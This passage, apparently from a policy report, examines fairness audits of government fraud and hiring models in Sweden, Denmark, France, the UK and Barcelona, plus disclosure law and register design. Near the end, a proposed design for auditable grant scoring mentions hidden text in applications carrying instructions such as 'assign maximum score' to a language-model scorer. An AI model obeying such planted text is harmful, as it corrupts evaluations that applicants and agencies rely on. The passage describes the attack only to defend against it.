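|---|---|---|---|
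| Women compared with men | Over 1.5 times as high | Over 1.7 times as high | 1.08 times as high for men |
| Foreign compared with Swedish background | Nearly 2.5 times as high | 2.4 times as high | 1.20 times as high for foreign background |
| No degree compared with a degree | 3.3 times as high | Over 3 times as high | 1.19 times as high for no degree |
| Income below compared with above the median | 3.0 times as high | Over 3 times as high | 1.09 times as high for below the median |

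The measures disagree in three of the four rows. Someone who wants flags to be equally reliable for everyone would say that the model was harder on people with a Swedish background, while someone concerned about needless investigations would say the opposite.

Women fared worse than men on all three measures. The model flagged them more often, its flags on them were slightly less accurate, and it wrongly flagged them more often. The random checks also found that women did not make more mistakes than men, so a higher base rate cannot justify the disparity. This makes the disparity the strongest finding in the investigation.

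The agency did not dispute the analysis. It argued that its models are more accurate than random selection, and that being wrongly selected is not a disadvantage because a human investigator always makes the final decision. The second argument is weak, since an investigation can delay money a family needs even if it ends in their favor.

After the 2018 report, the agency wrote its own fairness test, which the 2017 model would have passed. The agency looks more closely at a group only if its share of flagged cases is at least double or at most half its share of the random sample, or if the two shares differ by more than 30 percentage points. A group that made up half of all applicants could therefore account for nearly 80% of those flagged without prompting a closer look.

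The agency's estimate of fraud is also questionable because it counted any application with two or more wrongly paid days as fraud, without finding out whether the parent had meant to cheat. By that rule, nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes were fraudulent. With a cut-off of four days, the figure would have been just over 6%.

In June 2025, Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, began investigating whether the agency, Försäkringskassan, had complied with privacy law when selecting parents for checks. The agency then stopped using the model, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. IMY closed the case in its *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* without settling whether the model had discriminated. In a 2026 report, Försäkringskassan still lists risk-based selection profiles among the tools it is developing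 and evaluating.

### France and Denmark

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. The journalists obtained a working copy of the model but no data on outcomes, so, as in Rotterdam, they could not tell how accurate its flags were for different groups. As of June 2025, campaigners were taking the agency to court, claiming that the algorithm discriminates against people with low incomes or disabilities.

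Denmark's benefits agency gave Amnesty International redacted design documents but no code or data. In GIJN's *How We Did It*, Amnesty's researchers describe a model called Really Single, which looks for people who claim benefits for single people but may live with a partner. Its inputs include "atypical" living arrangements, which could count against migrant families who live with grandparents. Another model, Model Abroad, scores people on their ties to countries outside the European Economic Area.

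The models' inputs give good reason to suspect discrimination but do not show how often it happens. The agency refused a joint audit, saying the data were too sensitive and details of the models would help fraudsters. It also said that it has no demographic data on the people it scores and that it overwrites its records of who was rated high-risk. If so, the agency can't check its past flags for bias either.

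Annika Jacobsen, who runs the Danish data unit, defended its work by saying, "I am here to catch cheaters." But Copenhagen chose to investigate only 13% of the cases her unit flagged, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Local officials apparently did not think most of the flagged cases were worth pursuing.

### The UK's advances model

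New claimants of Universal Credit who can't wait for their first payment can ask for an advance, which they later repay. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. Claimants once had to attend an interview to get an advance. After DWP let people apply online, fraudsters exploited the change. Government auditors reported about 100,000 suspected false claims in the first year and a half, worth between £98 million and £147 million.

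In 2021 DWP introduced a machine learning model, trained on the outcomes of past requests, that scores each request before payment. If the model rates a request as high-risk, staff review the evidence and decide whether to pay. They review these requests alongside a random sample of low-risk ones and do not see the scores. Someone who is refused can apply again, and the refusal does not end their Universal Credit claim.

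After years of pressure from campaigners, DWP published a fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, in July 2025. The assessment compared groups by how often the model referred their requests to staff and how often staff then rejected those requests. It treated a rejection as proof that the referral was correct. In this table, 2 means twice the rate of the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
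|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Did not report one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The results for older claimants are the clearest sign of a fault. The model referred people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but those referrals were little more than half as likely to be correct. The excess begins at age 45, not 35 as some reports say, because people aged 35 to 44 are the comparison group. The figure of 49 for those over 65 is less alarming than it looks, because they made up only 0.1% of the data and qualify only in unusual circumstances.

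DWP considered a result good if both figures were above 1 or both were below it. This rule is too generous to the model. Couples passed because both of their figures were below 1. The model referred them slightly less often than single people, but its referrals of couples were only about a quarter as likely to be correct, which suggests that it judges their requests poorly.

### What equal rejection rates mean

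The result for nationality is harder to interpret. Staff rejected referred requests from UK and non-UK nationals at about the same rate, so the model's precision was about equal for the two groups. Suppose the model refers 100 of 10,000 requests from UK nationals and 227 of 10,000 from non-UK nationals, and staff reject 20% of the referred requests in each group.

| | UK nationals | Non-UK nationals |
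|---|---|---|
| Referred | 100 | 227 |
| Rejected by staff | 20 | 45 |
| Approved by staff | 80 | 182 |

Equal rejection rates mean that a referral was about as reliable for either group, but not that both groups bore the same burden. Non-UK nationals were also about 2.3 times as likely to make a request that the model referred and staff then approved.

These rates also don't show whether non-UK nationals made more fraudulent requests. In this example, the model might have missed another 100 fraudulent requests from UK nationals and 75 from others. The total would then be 120 in each group, and the model would simply have scrutinised non-UK nationals more heavily. Or it might have missed 100 from UK nationals and 227 from others, and fraud would then be more than twice as common among non-UK nationals. DWP's random sample of low-risk requests could help to settle this, but the assessment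 does not break down the results by nationality.

A rejection is also a staff member's judgment and does not prove fraud. Even without seeing the score, staff could be stricter with foreign documents, which would make the model's referrals of non-UK nationals look more accurate than they were.

DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination and that it was reasonable to keep using the model. It emphasized that staff make every decision and that referral delays a legitimate payment by a median of one day. A day can matter to someone who has no money for food, and the median does not show how long the longest delays were. DWP accepted that the model was not working as well as expected for older claimants and promised to retrain it to reduce the gaps between age groups and between nationalities.

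UK equality law protects nine characteristics, including race, sex and disability, but DWP could test only age. It requires usable answers from at least 70% of claimants for such analysis, but its equality questions are optional and the high-risk group fell below that threshold. DWP also analyzed nationality, couples and reported illness, but warned that these can't stand in for race, marriage or disability. In evidence to Parliament, Amnesty International said that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

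In *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, Big Brother Watch says that the model is "riddled with algorithmic bias" and wants DWP to stop using any tool with unexplained bias. The group counts illness among the characteristics with disparities, but in the 2025 figures the disparity favored people who reported an illness, who were much less likely to be referred.

### Three times better, for under £5 million

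DWP often says that the model is three times better at identifying fraud risk than random selection. The exact figure for 2024–25 is 2.9, which compares the requests that the model referred with a sample that combined high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". DWP does not explain whether this means that half the sample was high-risk or that it sampled the same fraction of each type. In the first case, DWP must have adjusted the figure, because the fraud rate among high-risk requests can't be more than twice the rate in a sample that is half high-risk. In the second, the sample is representative and the figure needs no adjustment.

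Even if the model is 2.9 times as good as chance, most of the people it refers may have made legitimate requests. DWP estimates that fraud and error on advances in 2024–25 came to between £0 and £60 million, or at most 7.5% of the money it advanced. If the share of wrongful requests was similar, no more than about 22% of the model's referrals would be correct.

The model's direct savings were small. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes DWP's top official, Peter Schofield, telling Parliament that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. That is about 2,300 requests a year, at a saving of at most about £700 per request. Fraud on advances has fallen by far more than this since 2020, and Schofield said that improvements to DWP's controls as a whole had indirectly prevented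 a considerably larger amount.

DWP did not tell Trendall what the model cost, so it is unclear whether the model saved money overall. The £5 million also leaves out any fraudsters whom the model deterred from applying. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, said the figure "raises questions about the proportionality" of the tool. When asked, DWP repeated that the model was three times better at identifying fraud risk and said people always make the final decision. Neither point shows whether the savings justify the cost and the extra checks on legitimate claimants.

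### Seventeen blank fields and a classified answer

In December 2025 DWP released *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of how the tool works, under a government transparency standard. DWP withheld 17 fields because it said the information could help criminals. The withheld fields include the model's name and version number, the data it learned from, how DWP cleaned that data, and the number of requests the model scores.

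Secrecy about the exact inputs may be justified, but a fraudster seems unlikely to gain anything from knowing a version number. The same is true of the tool's scale, since DWP already publishes the numbers for the benefit whose requests it screens. Big Brother Watch says the model scored about a million people in a year and that DWP went to court to keep details of its data risks secret.

DWP had also resisted naming its tools. In September 2025 the Information Commissioner ordered it to release a list of the AI tools it planned to register (ICO, *Decision notice*, 2025). DWP had argued that it would publish the information at a time of its own choosing. The Commissioner found this unreasonable because DWP had set no date and some of the tools were already in use. The order covered only the list, not the details of the advances model.

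The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the post-Brexit rights of EU citizens living in the UK, examined whether the advances model discriminated by nationality. On August 6, 2026, it decided to take no further action. According to the IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), officials showed the IMA classified information, which satisfied it that "nationality, or similar, is not a risk factor in the model" and that the safeguards were effective.

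The IMA's conclusion is evidence that DWP did not repeat the error of the Dutch childcare benefit model, which used citizenship as an input, but it doesn't explain why DWP's model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often. Amsterdam also left nationality out of Smart Check, and the original version still flagged non-Dutch applicants far more often because other inputs were associated with nationality. The IMA's conclusion also covers only citizens of the EU and a few neighboring countries with rights under the Brexit agreements, whereas DWP's figure covers all non-UK nationals.

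The retrained model would provide a better test. In April 2026 DWP planned to publish an "effectiveness assessment", including details of the changes, later that year. The IMA's decision refers to the July 2025 assessment but not to any results from after the retraining.

### Five years of decisions in Barcelona

Most of these tests covered one version of a model or a single year. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) covers a much longer period. It reports an audit of about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies, from September 2017 to September 2022, at Barcelona Activa, a public agency that helps people find jobs. Staff search for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue, review the results and send a shortlist to the employer. Being selected benefits the person, unlike being flagged for fraud.

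Overall, the system looked fair to women. They made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the auditors found large gaps when they divided the vacancies and candidates into groups.

| | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Salary of €15,000–24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% |
| Full-time jobs | 9.0% | 11.9% |
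| Part-time jobs | 12.1% | 11.7% |
| Candidates aged 46–55 | 10.4% | 13.3% |

An audit that compared only the total number of men and women hired would have missed all of this. The hiring total is also less reliable than the shortlists, because the agency does not systematically collect information on what employers do after they receive a shortlist.

In 2017 men were about 6.5 percentage points more likely than women to be shortlisted, but by 2022 the gap was less than 1.3 points. The overall shortlisting rate halved over the same period, from about 18% to 9%. That alone would have reduced the gap only to about 3 points, so the relative difference between men and women also seems to have narrowed. An audit of only one of these years would have given a misleading picture of the other.

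Some findings are weaker. The shortlisting rate was 10.3% for Spanish candidates and 6.5% for candidates from outside the EU, but there were only 242 non-EU candidates, and the auditors had no information on language skills. The data contained nobody aged 55 or over, though that age group makes up 15.6% of the city's labor force. The agency may have failed to reach these people, or someone may have removed their records.

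The auditors also had no records of candidates' qualifications or experience, so they could not tell how much of the gap between men and women reflected differences in suitability. People with more education, most of whom were women, were shortlisted about 40% less often than high school graduates, so some of the gap may come from employers or staff rejecting candidates as overqualified.

Barcelona Activa cooperated with the audit but could not supply the most important missing information. TalentClue had not told the agency how the platform matches and ranks candidates. The platform also lets agency staff filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency kept no record of their searches, so nobody can now find out how often they used those filters.

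## What the law requires agencies to disclose and explain

Most people who tested European welfare models got access to them through an agency's goodwill, their own persistence or, in Rotterdam, an accident. The law gave them few rights to see a tool that only chooses whom to investigate. It requires much more of an agency that takes away someone's benefits, job or money, because that person usually has a right to know the reason and to dispute the decision.

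### Freedom to choose targets

The leading American case on enforcement discretion is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Death row prisoners had asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using certain drugs in lethal injections, a use the agency had never approved. The agency refused. The Supreme Court held that courts should normally not review such refusals, because an agency knows better than a court where its limited staff would do the most good. It added that an agency usually isn't coercing anyone when it declines to act, and that an agency's action gives a court something to review.

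When a tool flags a taxpayer for an audit, the IRS's decision to open it is hard to challenge because courts normally wait for an agency's final decision. The taxpayer has nothing to appeal if the audit ends with no change, and if it ends with a bill, a court will generally consider whether the taxpayer owes the money, not why the IRS picked them.

*Heckler* left open whether courts could review a general policy so extreme that the agency had abandoned its legal duties. A model that never selected a whole class of violators might look like such a policy. The random forest in Black and colleagues' study chose nobody from the top fifth of earners, but even that might not qualify if the IRS audited those people in other ways.

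Agencies may not choose targets by race, but it is hard to prove that an agency has done so. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), which concerned drug prosecutions, the Supreme Court said defendants must produce some evidence that prosecutors had spared similar people of other races before they could obtain the government's records. A taxpayer held to that standard would struggle to meet it, because only the IRS has the records that contain the evidence.

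Some laws let agencies keep their selection methods secret. Under the US tax code, the IRS need not disclose its standards for choosing which returns to audit if the Treasury decides that disclosure would seriously impair enforcement. In the UK, people can normally ask to see their personal data. But the Data Protection Act 2018 lets a department withhold a person's risk classification in a system for collecting tax or detecting benefit fraud, if revealing it would stop the system from working effectively.

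### Why one hearing at a time is not enough

The US Constitution requires due process, meaning fair procedure, before the government takes someone's liberty or property. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told courts to decide how much procedure is due by weighing what the person stands to lose, how much an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and how much it would burden the government.

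In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that automation changes this calculation. Suppose a faulty rule wrongly costs 10,000 people $300 each. Examining the software in detail for one person's hearing might cost $50,000, far more than that person's $300 claim, but it could correct $3 million of mistakes. Citron therefore wanted courts to count the benefit to everyone the rule affects.

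She also pointed out that programmers can change the law by accident. The programmers who built Colorado's benefits system put more than 900 incorrect rules into it, and nobody had a chance to comment on them because officials did not know they were making rules. Robodebt later relied on an unlawful averaging rule, which stayed in use for a long time despite individual appeals.

Citron proposed that systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, that hearing officers explain in detail how they relied on a computer's result, and that agencies release their source code. An audit trail works well for fixed rules but is less useful for a random forest, where the trail for one person may run through hundreds of trees.

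### What courts have made governments reveal

Courts have mostly dealt with secret tools by stopping their use, and have ordered disclosure less often.

| Case | What the tool did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2016 | Set care budgets for disabled adults | The state had to reveal its formula, and a judge found the tool unlawful |
| Houston, 2017 | Scored teachers | The school district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify |
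| Arkansas, 2018 | Set hours of home care | A judge struck down the rule because the state had not given proper public notice |
| SyRI, Netherlands, 2020 | Flagged people for fraud investigations | A court struck down the law, but the model stayed secret |
| Dun & Bradstreet Austria, EU, 2025 | Scored people's credit | The company had to explain how it used a person's data |

Idaho cut the care budgets of many people with developmental disabilities and at first called the formula it had used a trade secret. After a court ordered the state to release the formula, experts found that the developers had thrown out about two thirds of their records because of errors and gaps. The judge concluded that the formula was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily.

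The Arkansas lawsuit also revealed errors, including software that did not properly account for diabetes. But the judge based the ruling on the lack of notice, which a state can fix by properly announcing the same algorithm.

Houston's school district used a private company's software to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test scores. The company would not reveal its method, and the district would not correct an individual teacher's score because any change could alter other teachers' scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a judge allowed the due process claim to go to trial because teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right. He thought the proper remedy was to end the policy while keeping the trade secrets protected. The case settled before a final ruling on the claim.

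The three American cases concerned a job or a benefit. The SyRI case went further because it involved a tool that only selected people for investigation. SyRI, or System Risk Indication, linked records from many Dutch government bodies to find possible benefit, tax and labor fraud. A hit produced a "risk report" that the government could keep for up to two years. The government refused to disclose the model or its indicators, saying people would adjust their behavior.

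The District Court of The Hague held in February 2020 that the SyRI law violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But the law did not require officials to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or produced a report on them, and the court could not check how the model worked. It was also concerned that the government had used SyRI only in poorer neighborhoods, which could reinforce bias. The judgment shows that a European government may lose the power to use a risk model if it can't give a court enough information to judge the safeguards, though it does not give everyone a right to see the model.

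### What counts as an explanation

EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in a case about a woman whom an Austrian phone company had refused a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain, in terms she could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

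A company can't defeat this right just by claiming a trade secret. It has to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

Telling people what would have changed their risk score can expose an unfair rule, but it can also help someone cheat. In the Dutch student grant example, a vocational student had a risk score of 84, above the cut-off of 80. If the government told the student that the score would have been 70 in higher professional education, it would reveal that the score depended on the type of education, which is questionable. If it told the student how much farther from their parents they would need to live to score below 80, a dishonest student could register at a friend's address.

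The ruling also covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect. A benefits agency can argue that its model only picks cases and that an official decides each one. This argument will not always succeed, because the court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as the decision if a lender relies on it heavily. EU law also lets governments restrict access rights for purposes such as tax enforcement.

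### United States: rules for agencies, but no rights for the public

The main federal rules are in a memorandum, M-25-21, from the White House's budget office. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses and sets extra duties for "high-impact" AI. It presumes that AI is high-impact if it is the principal basis for an agency's decision or action in certain areas, including detecting fraud in government services and assessing individuals' risk in law enforcement. For each high-impact use, an agency must:

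- test the AI before using it
- assess its expected benefits and its effects on privacy and civil rights
- monitor it for harm
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight
- offer human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback.

The assessment must compare the AI with the agency's existing process, and a reviewer who did not help develop the AI must check the work. If a vendor withholds its code, the agency can run test cases through the system and examine the results. These requirements are useful, but the reviewer works for the same agency, and the memorandum does not require the agency to publish the assessment.

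It also doesn't require agencies to tell people that AI played a part in their case, and people who don't know this can't easily use a right to human review. The executive order behind the previous administration's rules had told the budget office to include notice among the minimum practices it required.

OMB's memorandum excludes software that follows only rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't cover the wage averaging in Michigan. Small pilots are exempt under certain conditions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. Intelligence agencies need not apply the practices, and the memorandum does not cover national security systems. It also creates no rights for the public, so a claimant can't sue an agency merely for ignoring it.

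Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to comply or stop using the AI. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports on what 28 of them had done. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for the 90 high-impact uses it had in operation and moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended any use that did not comply. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that no independent review was complete.

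The Energy Department reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot software as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. Both decisions may well be right, since neither kind of tool obviously threatens anyone's rights, but agencies that classify their own tools have a reason to choose the label with fewer requirements. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had posted no updated inventories when FedScoop checked. Homeland Security was partly shut down at the time, but it had known about the deadline for a year.

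The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, has recommended two disclosures about enforcement tools that are not in M-25-21. Its *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (2024) says that when agencies notify someone of a step in an audit, inspection or prosecution, they should specify whether a tool provided a "meaningful basis" for that step. They should also list on their websites the tools they meaningfully use to find violations, with the sources and nature of the data.

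"Meaningful basis" covers more than "principal basis". Suppose an SEC examiner visits an investment adviser because of a high risk score, a customer complaint and a long gap since the last visit. The score may not be the principal basis, but it was probably a meaningful one. Under the recommendation, the SEC would tell the adviser that a tool was involved, but not how it worked.

Telling people this much would give away very little and let them ask better questions. But ACUS's advice is not binding. ACUS also does not ask agencies to publish error rates, so people could learn that a tool had flagged them without finding out how often the tool is wrong.

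### European Union: stronger duties, later dates

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits. Before using such a system, a public body must assess its effects on fundamental rights (European Commission, *Article 27*). The body must also register the use in an EU database (European Commission, *Article 49*). Under other articles, it must tell people when the system helps make decisions about them, and anyone seriously harmed by such a decision has a right to an explanation of the system's role.

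Two large areas remain outside public view. Registrations for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a non-public section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see, according to the text of the Act reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. One of the Act's introductory notes says that tools for the administrative work of tax and customs authorities do not count as law enforcement AI, so a model that picks tax returns for ordinary audits may fall outside the high-risk rules altogether. A childcare benefit model like the Dutch one would probably be covered even though a tax authority ran it, because it affected a benefit.

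The main duties were to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in the technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

| Benefit tool | When the main duties apply |
|---|---|
| First used on or after December 2, 2027 | From the start |
| Already in use by then, with a significant design change later | From the change |
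| Already in use by then, with no significant change | By August 2, 2030 |

Some law firms read the 2030 deadline more broadly. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* (2026) applies it to all high-risk systems meant for public authorities, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) applies it to any type of AI system meant for them. But the deadline appears in a paragraph about systems already in use, so a new benefit model probably has to comply from December 2027. Under either reading, an agency that starts using a model in late 2027 and leaves its design unchanged could have more than two and a half years before the duties apply.

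The European Union has postponed the rules in the AI Act that define which systems are high-risk. It did not formally postpone the duty to register these systems, but that duty probably has little practical effect until those rules apply.

Developers can also argue that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission had proposed to stop requiring them to register such systems, but lawmakers rejected this and only simplified the form, according to Cooley. That was sensible, because otherwise outsiders could not have seen which tools developers had excused from the rules. The exemption doesn't cover models that profile individuals, which should keep most fraud scores within the Act.

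The amendment may also make it easier to test for bias. Many agencies say they can't compare ethnic groups because they have no data on ethnicity. The European Union now lets more organizations process such sensitive data to find and correct bias, provided that no other data would work. They must protect the data and delete it afterwards. The amendment does not require them to test for bias.

### United Kingdom: a standard without a statute

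The UK relies on the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing a tool's purpose, data, performance, human oversight and risks. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or interact with them directly. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in 2024 through policy rather than an act of Parliament. Departments can withhold information for reasons such as security or crime prevention, so a published record may lack the most important details. The Department for Work and Pensions left 17 fields blank in its record for the benefit advances model.

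The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the rules on decisions made without "meaningful human involvement", but it did not turn the standard into law. Organizations used to need one of a few specific justifications for making significant decisions this way. They now have much more freedom, unless they use especially sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. But they must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

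These safeguards do little for someone whom a fraud model selects for review. DWP says that its staff make every decision on an advance, which would put the model outside the rules if their involvement is meaningful. Dutch civil servants also reviewed childcare benefit cases flagged by a model, but they didn't know why it had flagged each case. A British court might well find that this kind of review is not meaningful involvement. The Act requires decision makers to consider how far a decision depends on profiling, but it does not specify how much a reviewer has to know.

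### Do registers inform anyone?

Registers of government AI are often incomplete or inaccurate at first. In the United States, GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in the inventories of 15 of 20 agencies for fiscal 2022, and two agencies had listed software that they later decided was not AI. In the UK, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025, almost a year after the standard became mandatory. The National Audit Office had found more than 70 AI uses in government in a 2023 survey, though not all would have needed a record. The UK register has since grown and now includes DWP's tools for urgent messages and benefit advances.

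Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025, listing 409 systems from 42 organizations. For *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), Das, Tessono and colleagues read every entry to see what the public could learn from it. Each entry gives basic facts such as the system's purpose, users, developer, data sources and results.

About 86% of the systems are for government employees, but these internal tools can still affect the public, for example when an employee uses one to decide whom to stop at the border. The border agency's Fuzzy Search helps flag high-risk travelers and goods, and draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Its entry has almost no information on how officers interpret a match, and none on whether they have to act on a flag.

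Nearly a quarter of the entries also do not specify their data. Few explain how staff learn to use a tool or recognize its mistakes, and many do not mention uncertainty, even for tasks such as classifying documents, where errors are inevitable. Canada also requires agencies to assess the impact of automated decision systems and publish the results. Das and colleagues cite a separate count in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had a public assessment.

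The register does not list Chinook by name, although immigration officials use it to process visa applications and critics have raised concerns about it for years. The researchers could not tell whether the government had left it out or described it under another name. The immigration department has said that Chinook does not use AI, which may explain its absence. If so, the register, like the American rules, misses simple software that can affect people's lives as much as machine learning can.

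Das and colleagues argue that registers influence what people think needs scrutiny. A form with a field for what a tool can do, but none for how often officials overrule it, encourages readers to think of the tool as office equipment rather than part of a decision. This criticism of the form is fair, but the study examined only the register's entries, so it can't show whether agencies train their staff badly or just fail to mention the training. It also didn't test whether anyone uses the register.

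Even a register entry with little detail can help people request more information. Early requests to DWP were more successful when they named a document, and a register supplies names. A journalist who finds Fuzzy Search in the register can ask for its error rates, the instructions to officers and any impact assessment. A register works best as an index to more detailed records, so someone must have a right to see those records.

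### Between publication and secrecy

An agency can usually publish its tool's error rates, overall and for each group, without helping violators. The AI Act goes some way toward requiring this. A developer must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, which normally go into the public database. But published rates can't show why they differ between groups, and readers have to trust that the agency counted correctly and that the violations it recorded are real.

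An auditor with confidential access to the model, the scores and a random sample of case files can rerun the calculations, look for inputs that stand in for race or nationality, and check whether the agency counts unanswered letters as "fraud". The amended AI Act will let bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, request documents from the authority that supervises the AI market, which must get them from the agency or developer if necessary. This covers only documentation that the Act requires, so an equality regulator might still need other powers to get case files.

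The weakness of confidential access is that the public has to trust the auditor. For example, the public could not check the classified information that reassured the UK's Independent Monitoring Authority about the advances model. An auditor can reduce this problem by publishing the questions, tests and totals while keeping the sensitive inputs secret, much as the researchers who studied race in IRS audits did.

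An auditor also needs to know that the model they examined is the one the agency uses. A cryptographic hash function can help by turning a file of any size into a short fingerprint, which changes if even one number in the file changes. An agency can publish its model's fingerprint without revealing the model. If the auditor later receives a model with the same fingerprint, it is the same model, but the agency could still have run a different one on real cases.

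Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a way to close that gap for agencies that use language models to help score grant applications:

1. Software takes a fingerprint of the application as submitted. It then removes hidden text, which might contain instructions such as "assign maximum score", records what it removed, and takes a second fingerprint.
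2. A protected area of a computer chip loads the model and the scoring rules. Not even the computer's operator can read or alter what is inside.
3. The chip measures what it has loaded and signs a report that includes a fresh number chosen by the auditor.
4. The auditor checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the measurement matches the approved version, and that the number is the right one. An old report would contain a different number.
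5. The system signs a record that links the application, the model, the scoring rules, the time and the result.

This process is called remote attestation. It could show that the agency used the approved model, did not secretly alter the application beforehand and did not change the score afterwards. Bicakci notes that it does not show that the score was fair or correct. Robodebt could have passed such a check, since its software did what officials wanted. Attestation also depends on trust in the chip's manufacturer and on someone having examined the approved version.

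Attestation would be most useful where the dispute is about which model an agency ran. If an auditor tests version 3 of a fraud model and the agency quietly switches to version 4, the measurements will no longer match. Attestation can't show whether the agency scored only some people, or whether officials ignored the scores, unless the agency also keeps reliable records of those steps. The design is a proposal, and Bicakci does not report testing it in a working agency.

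A zero-knowledge proof offers a stronger guarantee. It lets an agency prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular result from a particular input, without revealing the model or requiring anyone to trust a chip. Bicakci considers such proofs far too computationally demanding for routine use with language models that have tens of billions of parameters. Many enforcement tools are much smaller. DWP's model for urgent messages mostly adds up weights, so the computation required should be much less of an obstacle there. But proving that the agency added the weights correctly would not show whether it had chosen the right ones.
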